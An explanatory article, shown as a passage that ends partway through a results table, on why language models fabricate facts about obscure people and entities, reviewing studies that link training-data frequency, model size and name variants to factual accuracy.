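# Why generative models fabricate details about rarely mentioned people and entities

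## What does a language model know about a person, and how can it go wrong?

Generative models are computer programs that learn to produce text or images from very large collections of human-made examples. They describe obscure people much less accurately than famous ones. When asked about someone who rarely appears in its training data, a model may invent a birthplace, assume a typical career or substitute another person's history, often in the same fluent tone it uses for facts about a head of state. Models also fabricate details about villages, small companies and forgotten novels. Researchers use the word "entity" for any particular person, organisation, place or work that a text can mention.

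In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. When asked for the title of his doctoral dissertation, three popular chatbots each gave a different wrong title.

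### From text to stored facts

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given "The poet Dante was born in", it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model makes such predictions across an enormous body of text. After each batch, software adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) reports that the text used for the open OLMo 3 models runs to 7.4 trillion tokens. A great many documents in such a collection mention Dante together with Florence, and each mention pushes the parameters in the same direction, while a retired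 postmaster's birthplace may appear only once.

After training, the model has no library to consult, only its parameters. Whatever it can state from them alone is its parametric memory, and a test that allows it nothing else is a closed-book test. (Many chat products can also search the web, which changes the problem.)

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante Alighieri, place of birth, Florence). *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) takes triples from Wikidata, a public database, removes the object, rewrites the rest as a question and checks whether the model's reply contains the missing object. By this measure, a model's knowledge of a person is the set of triples it can complete. That set can have odd gaps. For example, a model may give a woman's profession correctly but fail to give her birthplace.

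After pretraining, a model only continues documents, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as in a quiz. Developers then put it through post-training, in which it learns to behave like an assistant from example conversations and ratings of its own replies. It can also learn to say "I don't know", which is called abstention. According to a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, penalties for wrong answers teach models to hedge or abstain on obscure questions. Kalai and colleagues see a stronger pressure to answer, because most of the tests developers use to judge their models give no credit for abstaining.

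### Why most people are in the long tail

Mentions of people are extremely unequal and follow a regular pattern. Jayin and Batac (2015), in *Finding trends and statistical patterns in name mentions in news*, extracted the personal names from three years of a Philippine daily newspaper, about 100,000 different names a year. When they ranked the names by number of mentions, the counts roughly followed a power law, falling as the rank raised to the power −0.7. The hundredth name therefore gets about one twenty-fifth as many mentions as the first, and the ten-thousandth about one in 630. The most mentioned people changed from month to month, and there was an election during the period, but the curve hardly changed from year to year. The newspaper named many people only once, such as victims and perpetrators of crimes, contest winners, and the subjects of obituaries.

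One explanation is that mentions breed mentions. Simkin and Roychowdhury (2013), in *A mathematical theory of fame*, took 392 German fighter pilots of the First World War, because a pilot's achievement has an agreed measure, the number of aircraft he shot down. They suppose that people come across a pilot's name at a rate proportional to the number of mentions already in circulation, and pass it on with a probability proportional to his achievement *A*. His fame *F*, counted in web pages, then grows exponentially with achievement, as *F* = *C*·e^(β*A*). High achievers are exponentially rare, with a density proportional to e^(−α*A*). Eliminating *A* from the two expressions leaves a power law:

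p(*F*) ∝ *F*^(−γ), where γ = 1 + α/β

The fitted values α ≈ 0.083 and β ≈ 0.074 give γ ≈ 2.1, compared with about 1.9 from the web counts. Manfred von Richthofen, the "Red Baron", had 1.6% of the victories but 27% of the web pages. The sixty pilots with the fewest victories together had 2.6% of the pages. Achievement accounts for only about half of the variation in the logarithm of fame, so the model shows roughly how such a curve can arise but leaves out a good deal of luck and politics. Hermann Göring, for example, came second in fame but about sixtieth in victories.

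Training data are lopsided in the same way. In one training text that *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) examines, the most mentioned person in the study has 9,598 mentions and the least mentioned has none; for countries, the range is 165,998 to 26. Image models learn from captions that are just as lopsided. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) searched a large collection of captioned web images for tens of thousands of celebrities and found Donald Trump more than twice as often as anyone else.

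The long tail is the great majority of entities and facts, each of which appears only rarely. The point where it begins is a convention. *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) ranks entities by popularity and divides them into a head, middle and tail that each hold about a third of the total popularity. Among the people in the film database IMDb, 34,903 are in the head, 87,645 in the middle and 7,111,496, or 98.31%, in the tail. These figures leave out most of humanity, who have no entry in the database.

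### Measuring how often a person appears

Developers of commercial models rarely publish their training data, and even when the data are open, counting how often an entity appears takes a lot of computing. So researchers use a measure of the entity's popularity as a stand-in.

The closest measure of how often a fact appears in text is the number of documents that mention both of the entities it connects. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, used software to link each name in several open text collections to a database entry. For the question of Dante's birthplace, they then counted the documents that contain both Dante and Florence. Counting only the person would be misleading, because a town councillor may appear in five hundred sets of minutes that never give her birthplace, and her total would still suggest that the model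 had every chance to learn it. Kandpal and colleagues found that when a pair appeared together in fewer than five documents, the count of either entity alone was no longer related to whether models answered correctly.

Finding a question's subject and its answer in the same document is still only weak evidence that the document states the fact connecting them. The same researchers read 300 of the documents their method had picked out and found that 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. When a model's training data are closed, researchers also have to guess how common a fact is in them from counts in open collections. The open collections agree closely about which trivia facts are common (rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97), so a count from one of them probably carries over to a closed collection, at least for the kind of fact that appears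 in trivia quizzes.

A plain text search for a person's name misses "she", "the mayor" and every nickname, and it picks up namesakes. Simkin and Roychowdhury had to drop the physicist Charles Wilson from a ranking of Nobel laureates because so many other people share his name. Adding nicknames to the search can make it less accurate. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) compared search methods on 1,000 entities in *LMEnt*, a Wikipedia-based training set with every mention linked to its entity. As they looked further down the results, 84% of the passages found by searching for an entity's full name were about that entity, compared with only 27% for one search that included aliases. Their linked index stayed above 97%. The name a text uses also matters, so *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps one count for the entity under all its names and another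 for the particular form that appears in the question.

Wikipedia page views are far easier to obtain. *When Not to Trust Language Models* used them for that reason, and because one can look up the subject's page from the question alone, without knowing the answer. But page views measure how often people read about a subject, not how much they wrote about it for a model to learn from. Views also jump when somebody dies or makes the news. In *The quantitative measure and statistical distribution of fame*, Ramirez and Hagen (2018) had fifty students compare the fame of twenty people who had recently died. Page views matched the students' ranking only moderately (a correlation of 0.52, against 0.83 for the number of edits to the page).

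Page views have a more serious weakness for rarely mentioned people. Mozafari and colleagues compared Wikipedia page views with mention counts in the complete OLMo training text, using the 200 most and the 200 least mentioned people from a random sample. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.82 across all 400 people, but only 0.003 among the 200 least mentioned. Using only the two extremes inflates the first figure, and noise in small counts lowers the second. Even so, page views evidently distinguish celebrities from unknowns but are almost no help in determining which of two unknowns appears more often in the training text, and people without a Wikipedia page have no page views at all.

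Researchers usually use a scholarly paper's citation count to estimate how often its details recur in the training text, as *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) does. Citations repeat a paper's title and authors but hardly ever where an author was born, so the count is a poor guide to what a model can say about the person, though it helps indicate what the model can say about the paper. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) instead count all the scholarly works on a topic. They concede that more papers may mean either more repetition of the same facts or more facts to remember.

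Both Kandpal and colleagues and *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* discard cases with a count of zero, since a zero may only mean that the linking software failed. This precaution is reasonable, but it excludes some of the people about whom models have the least information.

### Five answers to one question

Maren and Karin Oldquist are invented people. Maren translated Portuguese novels into Danish. She lived in Copenhagen and was born in Svendborg, a smaller Danish town. The training data contain her name on some forty title pages and in one obituary, the only document that gives her birthplace. Karin, a Swedish swimmer from Malmö, is much better known. Somebody asks a model where Maren Oldquist was born, and the model must answer without looking anything up.

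| Reply | Outcome | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Svendborg | Correct answer | The model completes the triple. |
| "I don't know" | Abstention | The model declines. |
| Hobro | Fabrication | A specific town, with no basis in anything the model learned about her. |
| Copenhagen | Substitution | A typical or better-known value takes the place of the true one. |
| Malmö | Identity confusion | A fact about Karin is stated of Maren. |

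*Head-to-Tail* includes real errors of these kinds. GPT-4 gave "actor" as the profession of a man who had worked on a film's visual effects, which looks like substitution. When asked who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996, it named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a more famous novel with that title, instead of the correct author, Stuart Woods.

The reply alone does not always show which label applies. "Copenhagen" might come from the title pages or from a general tendency to place Danes in their capital, and "Hobro" might be the birthplace of a third Oldquist. A correct answer can also be a guess. *When Not to Trust Language Models* found that models often get nationality right from the name alone, and that they tend to give the most common answer when a relation has few possible ones, such as red for a colour. If Maren had been born in Copenhagen, a model that had never encountered her name could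 have answered correctly.

A model can lack a fact without inventing one. If the obituary left no usable trace in the parameters, the model can produce "Svendborg" only by luck, but it can still answer "I don't know". Sun and colleagues scored right answers, wrong answers and admissions of being unsure separately. GPT-4 answered 31% of their questions correctly and LLaMA-33B, an early open model from Meta, 18%, so both lacked most of the facts tested. When GPT-4 did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer about 29% of the time and otherwise declined; LLaMA-33B gave a wrong answer 98% of the time. GPT-4 even made fewer errors about tail entities than about famous ones (16% of questions against 23%), because it declined questions about tail entities much more often. These models are from 2023, and the test's instructions invited them to reply "unsure", which users don't ordinarily do.

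### Why "hallucination" is too broad a word

False output of any sort is commonly called hallucination. The term covers both the three birthdays given for Kalai and another case in the same paper, where DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in the word DEEPSEEK. The miscount contradicts the question itself and has nothing to do with rare facts.

Researchers also disagree on whether "hallucination" implies confidence. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, would reserve the word for errors a model states without qualification, so a wrong answer such as "possibly Copenhagen, but I am not sure" would not count. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, take the same view. They audited papers with the word in their titles from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or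 plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own paper had done so.

The word also covers errors with different causes. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) separates cases where the model doesn't hold the answer from cases where it holds the answer but still gets the question wrong. Kim and colleagues propose asking the same question in about ten other wordings. If any of them produces "Svendborg", the model held the fact. If none does, the model may lack the fact, or may hold it but fail to retrieve it.

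That check sorts errors by what the model has stored, and it does not distinguish Hobro from Copenhagen or Malmö. The difference can matter a lot to the person concerned. Malmö is the birthplace of another woman named Oldquist, and a reader who searches for an Oldquist born there will find her.

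## How well does frequency in the training data predict what a model gets right?

In the founding study of this question, from 2022, Kandpal and colleagues compared several models' answers with the models' training data. For each question, they counted the documents that mention both its subject and its answer.

### Counting the documents behind a question

The researchers first ran DBpedia Spotlight, a program that matches names in text to database entries, on 2.1 terabytes of text from five collections, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. For each entity, they stored a list of the documents that mention it. They then ran the program on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two public sets of factual questions, and chose one entity from each question and one from its answer. If a question named several entities, they took the one that shared the most documents with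 the answer. Finally, they counted the documents that appeared in both entities' lists. For example, if Dante appeared in documents 12, 40 and 97, and Florence in documents 12, 97 and 305, the question of where Dante was born would have a count of two.

Only about a third of the documents counted contain enough information to answer the question, so a count of ten means that perhaps three documents state the fact.

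The researchers put the questions to two families of open models with public training text: GPT-Neo, with 125 million to 20 billion parameters, and BLOOM, with 560 million to 176 billion. Each prompt contained four solved examples followed by the question, and the researchers marked an answer correct only if it exactly matched an accepted one. Accuracy rose with the count for every model on both sets of questions. The largest model, BLOOM-176B, answered 25% of the trivia questions correctly when the count was around 10 and more than 55% when it was around 10,000.

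These models are outdated, and their percentages do not apply to current ones. The questions also leave out most of the long tail. Most TriviaQA questions are about facts with between a hundred and a hundred thousand supporting documents, so a fact that appears only once, such as a retired postmaster's birthplace, would fall below the graph's range.

### Are rare questions simply harder?

Questions about obscure subjects might be difficult in themselves, for example because they are vague or have several defensible answers. Kandpal and colleagues checked this using questions from Natural Questions that five people had each answered with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. They marked each person's answer against the other four. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training data, where the models did worst. This is probably because questions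 about rare facts tend to be simple and obscure subjects have shorter Wikipedia pages. GPT-Neo models showed roughly the same pattern as people when given the right paragraph to read.

This is good evidence that the rare questions are not badly posed. But the people were reading and did not have to remember anything. A fact can be easy to find on a page and still hard to learn, perhaps because it involves an unusual name or an exact date.

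The researchers also changed the training data. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a web collection called C4. They then grouped trivia questions by how many relevant documents each had (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), took 100 questions from each group, and deleted every document relevant to them, about 30% of C4. A second model, trained on what remained, did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents, while both did about equally badly on questions that originally had only a few.

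The second model had a slight handicap, because less text meant 30% fewer training steps. Kandpal and colleagues looked only at questions whose documents they had deleted, so they couldn't separate the effect of the handicap from the effect of the deletions. They could have measured the handicap with equally well-documented questions whose documents they had kept. Even so, accuracy on well-documented questions fell a lot, which is hard to explain unless the first model had learned the answers from those documents.

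The experiment shows very little about facts that were rare to begin with. If a model fails to learn a birthplace from three documents, removing them cannot make it less accurate on that fact. The experiment also compares having many documents with having none, so it cannot show how a fourth or tenth document would affect a model's answers about an obscure person. To learn that, researchers would have to add documents about rare facts, or reduce the documents about a common fact from thousands to a handful.

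### Predicting a thousand answers and predicting one

*When Not to Trust Language Models*, also from 2022, uses PopQA, a test designed for obscure subjects. It has 14,000 questions about 16 relations, such as a film's director, a person's occupation or the country a place is in. The researchers built it because existing question sets mostly concern popular subjects and phrase the same question in many ways.

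One study of ten models measured the correlation between the logarithm of the subject's page views and whether the answer was right. It was about 0.4 for the largest model, OpenAI's GPT-3 (davinci-003), and about 0.1 for a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters, among the smallest in the test. The correlation is probably weaker for small models because they answer few questions correctly, even about popular subjects. Accuracy rose clearly with popularity on questions that asked for a film's director, but not on questions that asked for a country, where models did well even on obscure subjects, apparently by guessing from the name.

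A correlation of 0.4 may look weak next to BLOOM's climb from 25% to 55%, but it isn't. Suppose a model has a 25% chance of answering each question in one half of a test and a 55% chance in the other half, so that it gets 40% right overall. The correlation between being in the better half and being answered correctly is then

(0.55 − 0.25) × 0.5 / √(0.40 × 0.60) ≈ 0.31

Frequency in the training data can predict a model's score on a thousand questions well without reliably predicting whether it will get one particular woman's birthplace right, because variation between single answers averages out over many questions.

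More recent work finds the same pattern. Gottesman and colleagues trained models with up to a billion parameters on Wikipedia. The models answered 7.4% of PopQA correctly overall, but 66% of the questions whose subject and answer often appear together in the training text. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* counts how often each question's subject is mentioned in the training text of three open model families, Pythia, OpenSciRef and OLMo 2. For questions that use the subject's standard name, the logarithm of that count has a correlation of 0.15 to 0.24 with accuracy. This is lower than the 0.4 for GPT-3, even though the GPT-3 figure is based on page views and not on counts from real training text. The models are different, and the count covers only the subject, not the subject together with the answer.

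Some of the remaining variation comes from which name the question uses. In a preliminary test with Pythia-12B, switching to another name for the same subject changed whether the answer was right in 23.7% of pairs. The model gave David Guetta's occupation as "DJ" but gave "actor" for Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms. It also answered incorrectly about a footballer under his full name, José García Castro, but correctly under his nickname, Pepillo II. Changes in spelling or punctuation hurt accuracy less than pseudonyms and initials did.

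Among names that appear equally often, the model still does better on those whose entities are mentioned more often across all their names. If a person publishes under one name and appears in public records under another, mentions of both names may therefore help the model answer questions about them, but it can still fail because a question uses one name rather than the other.

### Prominent people whom models do not know

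In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (July 2026), Li and Shi tested 36 models on 4,685 people, organisations and works. Their prompt began with "Tell me what you know about", followed by the name and a short description such as the person's job, employer and field. They asked for about 150 words, or for "unknown" if the model did not recognise the name.

Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, then grades each reply against a reference answer. A reply counts as recognition only if it contains a specific fact that is true of this person, hard to guess and absent from the description in the prompt. The score, called NameRank, is the share of the 36 models whose replies pass, so 0.12 means about four models recognized the person.

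| Group | Average NameRank |
|---|---|
| Authors listed on the GPT-5 system card | 0.09 |
| Gold medalists at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 0.12 |
| Working researchers | 0.40 |
| Authors of papers that won best-paper awards | 0.53 |
| People who introduced a named method | 0.65 |
| Named methods in machine learning | 0.92 |

(A system card is the document a developer publishes about a model's testing and risks, and GPT-5's lists a great many contributors.)

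Li and Shi conclude that models recognize things with distinctive names, and recognize people mainly through what they have made. The work scored higher than its creator in seven of ten pairs. For example, the software library Tianshou scored 0.78, while its creator, Jiayi Weng, scored 0.22. Mentioning the work in the prompt did not help models recall more about its creator (the average change was −0.01). Heavy use is not enough for recognition either. A popular Chinese course-review site scored only 0.14, and Li and Shi suggest that its users tell others what the site does without naming it.

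The low scores for medalists and listed authors fit the earlier finding that counting how often a name appears is not enough to predict what a model gets right. A list of contributors adds a mention of each person but gives no birthplace, career or achievement. The scoring also exaggerates the effect, because NameRank gives credit only for facts that are not already in the prompt. A young medalist is most likely to be mentioned in a table of results, and the prompt already includes her medal, so the model earns no credit for knowing the best-documented fact about her.

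Li and Shi did not count anything in training data either. They infer how much text exists about a name from what models can say about it. Their explanation in terms of named works is plausible, but it rests on comparing groups that differ in many other ways. For instance, they report that male computer scientists on university faculties scored 0.085 higher than female ones.

Forty-five fictional entities went through the same procedure to measure how much a model could score by guessing. The invented people and software projects scored about 0.01 on average. Invented papers scored 0.06, because a model can guess something true about a paper's contents from a descriptive title. These controls show that the judge rarely rewards fabrication, but they don't show that models rarely fabricate, because an invented biography and an honest "unknown" both score zero. About a third of the replies that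 were not refusals earned no recognition, some because they were wrong and others because they were too general.

The absolute numbers also depend on the judge. When GPT-5.1 graded a sample of the same replies, the score for working researchers fell from 0.42 to 0.18 and the score for olympiad medalists fell from 0.12 to 0.03, but the order of the groups stayed the same. The differences between groups are therefore more reliable than a claim that 40% of models know a typical researcher.

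Citations predict recognition only weakly. Among 603 working researchers, the number of citations explained about 22% of the variation in NameRank, and so did the h-index (the largest number *h* such that *h* of a researcher's papers have at least *h* citations each). Recognition rises from 0.18 in the tenth of researchers with the lowest h-index to 0.60 in the tenth with the highest, but people with similar records get very different scores. At the same level of citations, researchers at MIT and Berkeley scored higher than those at San Diego and Irvine. Li and Shi attribute the difference to how much English text there is about each institution.

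Page views are an even worse predictor for most of these people. Two thirds of the entities have no Wikipedia article. Among those that have one, views correlate strongly with recognition for actors (0.83) and athletes (0.86), but hardly at all for computer science faculty (0.11) or less-cited researchers (0.05). Mozafari and colleagues also found that page views were a poor predictor for the people mentioned least in the OLMo text.

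Being named in a widely read document may not measurably improve what models get right about a person, so low scores may not be due only to people being too new. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published the report on its V3 model in December 2024, so models whose training data end before then could not have learned from it. The report's many authors averaged 0.01 with those models and 0.12 with later ones. Better-known groups gained 0.35 between the same two sets of models, and Li and Shi conclude that newer models are better in general and that the report itself added nothing. The comparison doesn't establish this, because a group that starts near zero may gain fewer points for many reasons. The GPT-5 system card provides clearer evidence, since the people listed on it scored 0.05 with models whose training data end before its publication and 0.04 with later ones.

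### Asking the model how well it knows somebody

Counting how often a name appears in the training data is difficult, so it would be convenient to ask the model instead. Li and Shi showed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro thousands of pairs of names and asked each model which name it knew more about. They used these choices to calculate a ranking for each model, much as chess ratings are calculated from game results.

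The rankings followed general prominence. They correlated at 0.72 to 0.76 with the share of the 36 models that recognized a name. They also correlated at about 0.90 with each other, although the models that produced them came from three companies. Among the names a model recognized, its ranking had almost no correlation with how fully it had described them. Li and Shi take this to mean that a model's ranking reflects how famous somebody is rather than how much information the model itself has about them.

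The evidence for the second half of that claim is thin. The measure of how fully a model described somebody depends on the reference answer, because a dense reference is harder to cover than a bland one, and Li and Shi themselves warn against using it to compare entities. The models did fairly well at the simpler task of distinguishing people they had information about from people they didn't. When a model's earlier replies showed that it had information about only one of two people, it chose that person in 63% to 74% of cases and the other in 9% to 14%, and mostly declined to choose in the rest. A model chose a fictional person over a real one it had information about only once in 684 comparisons. Self-reports seem usable for identifying people a model has no information about, but not for judging how much it has about others.

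### Medical codes that barely follow frequency

A result in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the whole pattern. Three models received hospital discharge summaries with the medical phrases marked, and had to supply each phrase's code in SNOMED CT, a standard clinical vocabulary that numbers every concept. Between 14% and 19% of the codes they produced did not exist, but the share of invented codes for a concept had a correlation of only −0.04 with the concept's frequency. The models invented codes slightly more often for rarer concepts, and the effect is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0007), but it is far too small to be useful for prediction.

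Part of the explanation is probably that Born and colleagues counted concepts in 100,000 discharge summaries, not in training text. Doctors write the name of a condition in such notes but seldom its SNOMED code, so a concept can be common in hospitals while its code is rare in a model's training data. Abbreviations from routine blood tests, such as MCV and RDW, were among the phrases that most often led to invented codes.

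Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, looked at how often the codes themselves appear. They tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B on two other vocabularies, including the Human Phenotype Ontology, which lists signs and symptoms of disease. Its terms average 30,903 hits each in PubMed Central, a large archive of medical papers, while its codes average 1.1. GPT-4o gave the right code for only 8.8% of the terms. Exposure to the code was the strongest predictor of success, and the success rate was 0.3% for terms not yet used to describe a disease in the standard database. Frequency therefore predicts success with codes quite well if one counts mentions of the code and not just the condition. *AI integration in nephrology* describes a similar result from an earlier benchmark, in which models were more accurate on frequently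 used billing codes and on shorter ones.

Born and colleagues also correlated frequency only with non-existent codes, not with all wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the right code for 45% of the marked phrases and a non-existent one for 14%. For the remaining 41% or so, it gave a real code for some other concept, which did not count as an invention. By that standard, giving Hobro as Maren Oldquist's birthplace would not count as an invention even if she was born elsewhere, because Hobro is a real town. The prompt also required a code for every phrase, so the models could not abstain more often on the rare ones.

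Codes also differ from most facts about people in that a term gives no clue to its code, so a model that has not memorised the code cannot work it out. *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* (2024) gives the example of "kidney development" and "kidney morphogenesis", two closely related terms in a biology vocabulary, whose codes are 0001822 and 0060993. *From Memorization to Generalization* (2025) tested this by giving models extra training on pairs of terms and identifiers. The models also got some unseen pairs right when the identifiers were gene symbols, which resemble names, but not when they were arbitrary codes.

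Facts about a person fall between these extremes. A model can often guess a nationality from the name, but a birthday is nearly as arbitrary as a SNOMED code. A thousand documents that mention the person but not their birthday will not help a model learn it.

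## Would a larger model fix this, or is the fact stored and out of reach?

A model may get a rare fact wrong because it has too few parameters to store it. If so, larger models should know more about obscure people. Another possibility is that the model often stores such facts but cannot produce them when the question differs too much from the text it learned from. In that case, a model could improve without growing. A wrong answer such as "Hobro" for Maren Oldquist's birthplace could have either cause.

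### The forecasts of 2022

Kandpal and colleagues took questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents in the training data and plotted the accuracy of the BLOOM models against the logarithm of their size. The points lay almost on a straight line, which accounted for 98% of the variation (R² = 0.98). Extending the line suggests that a model would need more than 10^18 parameters, over five million times as many as the largest BLOOM, to match people or a strong system trained for the task. The paper's introduction puts the figure at 10^15, a thousand times lower, so the forecast is rough. The researchers also expected little from more data, since five times as much text usually brings only a small gain.

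*When Not to Trust Language Models* also found that larger models did little better on obscure subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects in its test, a model with 6 billion parameters got 15% right, one with 20 billion got 16%, and GPT-3, which was much larger, got 19%. Nearly all the improvement from size was on questions about subjects with more than about 10,000 page views a month.

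Both forecasts are now outdated. They are based on small, old models that had to answer immediately, and they assume that later models would differ only in size. They also rely only on direct questions, which can't distinguish facts the models never stored from facts they stored but failed to recall.

### A formula for size and rarity

In May 2026 Smith and colleagues put size and rarity into one equation. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, which ranged from energy, with 8.6 million works in the catalogue OpenAlex, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. The models produced 8,913 references. An automated service called SourceVerify compared each one's title, authors, year, venue and identifier with catalogue entries, adding to the score for details that matched and subtracting for details that were wrong. The researchers multiplied the result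 by a rating of how relevant the reference was, which gives a quality score between 0 and 1. The equation they fitted is

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

where *P* is the number of parameters in billions, *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

The reasoning behind the equation treats recall as picking a signal out of noise. A network represents each concept as a direction in a space with a limited number of dimensions, *N*. It has to hold far more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap, and reading out one concept also picks up a little of many others. Two random directions overlap by about 1/√*N*, so a larger network has less noise. A concept that appears more often in training has a stronger signal. If the signal grows as some power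 *b* of the concept's frequency *f*, the model can recall the concept when

*f*^*b* > 1/√*N*, or equivalently *b* log *f* + ½ log *N* > 0

Smith and colleagues then assume that *N* grows as a power of the parameter count and *f* as a power of the number of works. This turns the left-hand side into a weighted sum of log *P* and log *S* plus a constant, which is the expression inside σ. They could not check any of these power laws separately, and they say the data are consistent with the curve but do not rule out others.

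For a model with 405 billion parameters, the size of the largest Llama 3.1, the equation gives the following scores on a topic with 1.2 million works (about the number on climate change) and on the rural dropout topic:

- 1.2 million works: 1.48 × 2.607 + 0.46 × 6.079 − 5.19 ≈ 1.46, and σ(1.46) ≈ 0.81
- 32 works: 1.48 × 2.607 + 0.46 × 1.505 − 5.19 ≈ −0.64, and σ(−0.64) ≈ 0.35

In this equation, making a model ten times larger offsets a drop of more than 1,600-fold in the number of works on a topic, since the ratio of the two coefficients is 1.48/0.46 ≈ 3.2 and 10^3.2 ≈ 1,600. However, tenfold increases in size are expensive.

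Smith and colleagues estimate that a score of 0.90 on the rural dropout topic would take about 50 trillion parameters, roughly 30 times as many as in DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model they tested. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.43 on that topic and 0.90 on climate change. The estimate is a long extrapolation, because the equation behind it was fitted to models of at most 405 billion parameters. Solving the equation with the printed coefficients gives about 33 trillion. Moving the coefficient 1.48 up or down by its standard error of 0.09, with the others fixed, changes that result to about 18 or 65 trillion.

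The fit is moderate, with an R² of about 0.60 across 16 "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Size alone accounts for 42% of the variation and the number of works for another 18%. Models of the same size can differ in quality by as much as 0.23, presumably because of how their developers trained them. Another result supports the idea that larger models can recall more obscure material. Among the references that Llama 3.1 got right, the median paper had 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter version and 806 for the 405-billion one.

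The study is correlational. Nobody varied how often a topic appeared in training while holding everything else fixed, and larger models also tend to have better training data. The study covers only references, which have a regular format and appear in many catalogues, so the coefficients need not apply to birthplaces. A topic with 32 works also has few correct answers to a request for ten references, which may lower the score for reasons unrelated to memory. One author, Matthew Smith, co-founded SourceVerify and has a financial interest in it. The other four checked the service against human reviewers without him. SourceVerify's ratings matched the reviewers' 94% of the time, and it never accepted an invented reference, though it rejected some real ones.

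### Do newer models store more in the same space?

Recent small models match much larger ones from a few years ago on reasoning tests, but Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, looked for the same progress in factual knowledge and did not find it. Such progress might make a larger model unnecessary, because developers could fit more facts into a small one.

Li argues that a skill can become more compact but an arbitrary fact cannot. Suppose a model knows only that a club was founded at some point in the last 500 years. Choosing the right year takes about nine bits of information, because 2⁹ = 512, and better reasoning can't supply them. Li cites earlier work estimating that a model can store two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter, and another estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and a hundred passes through the data.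 The number of passes matters as much as the number of parameters, because a fact that appears in a single obituary is repeated far less often.

The test has 1,311 usable questions at seven levels of obscurity. Li set each question's level by which of six increasingly strong models first answered it correctly. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score (R² = 0.91). Some of these are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for any one token. Their total parameter count predicted the score better than the number in use (R² of 0.67 against 0.41), as one would expect if the limit is storage and not computation.

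Li then compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a given size, the score rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If factual knowledge had become more compact at the pace reported for reasoning, the rise would have been about 1.3 points a month.

This is the best evidence for the capacity account, and it also poses a problem for the recall account. If developers had become much better at helping models recall what they store, newer models should have scored higher than older ones of the same size. However, Li counts a refusal as a failure, and some newer models refuse far more often, so the extra refusals could hide an improvement in recall.

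Li also used the scores to guess the sizes of models whose developers do not disclose them. He estimates that GPT-5.5 is equivalent to a model with 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range from 1.5 to 15 trillion. By that estimate, Smith and colleagues' 50 trillion is about ten times the size of a leading model from the first half of 2026. A model that large would be costly, but far more feasible than one with 10^18 parameters.

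### Testing for facts that a model stores but cannot recall

Separating storage from recall requires a test that a model can pass whenever it has stored a fact, even if it answers questions badly. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a test, called WikiProfile, and applies it to 13 models. The test contains 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles.

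One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. To test whether a model has encoded the fact, the researchers give it the article's opening up to Paterson's name and ask it to continue. They also give it the same passage followed by a question about the bassist. Both tasks recreate the context in which the fact probably appeared during pretraining. The researchers count the fact as encoded if the model passes either task.

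To test whether the model knows the fact, they take the passage away and ask four questions. Two ask for the bassist in different wordings, and two name Paterson and ask for the band. The model has to pass all four questions. It gets eight attempts at each and passes if more than half of the gradable answers are correct.

The researchers ask the four questions with and without "thinking", in which the model writes intermediate text before it answers. They never allow thinking in the encoding tests, because a model might use it to work out a fact it had not stored.

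| Model | Not encoded | Encoded, known without thinking | Encoded, known only with thinking | Encoded, not known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.7% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.6% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
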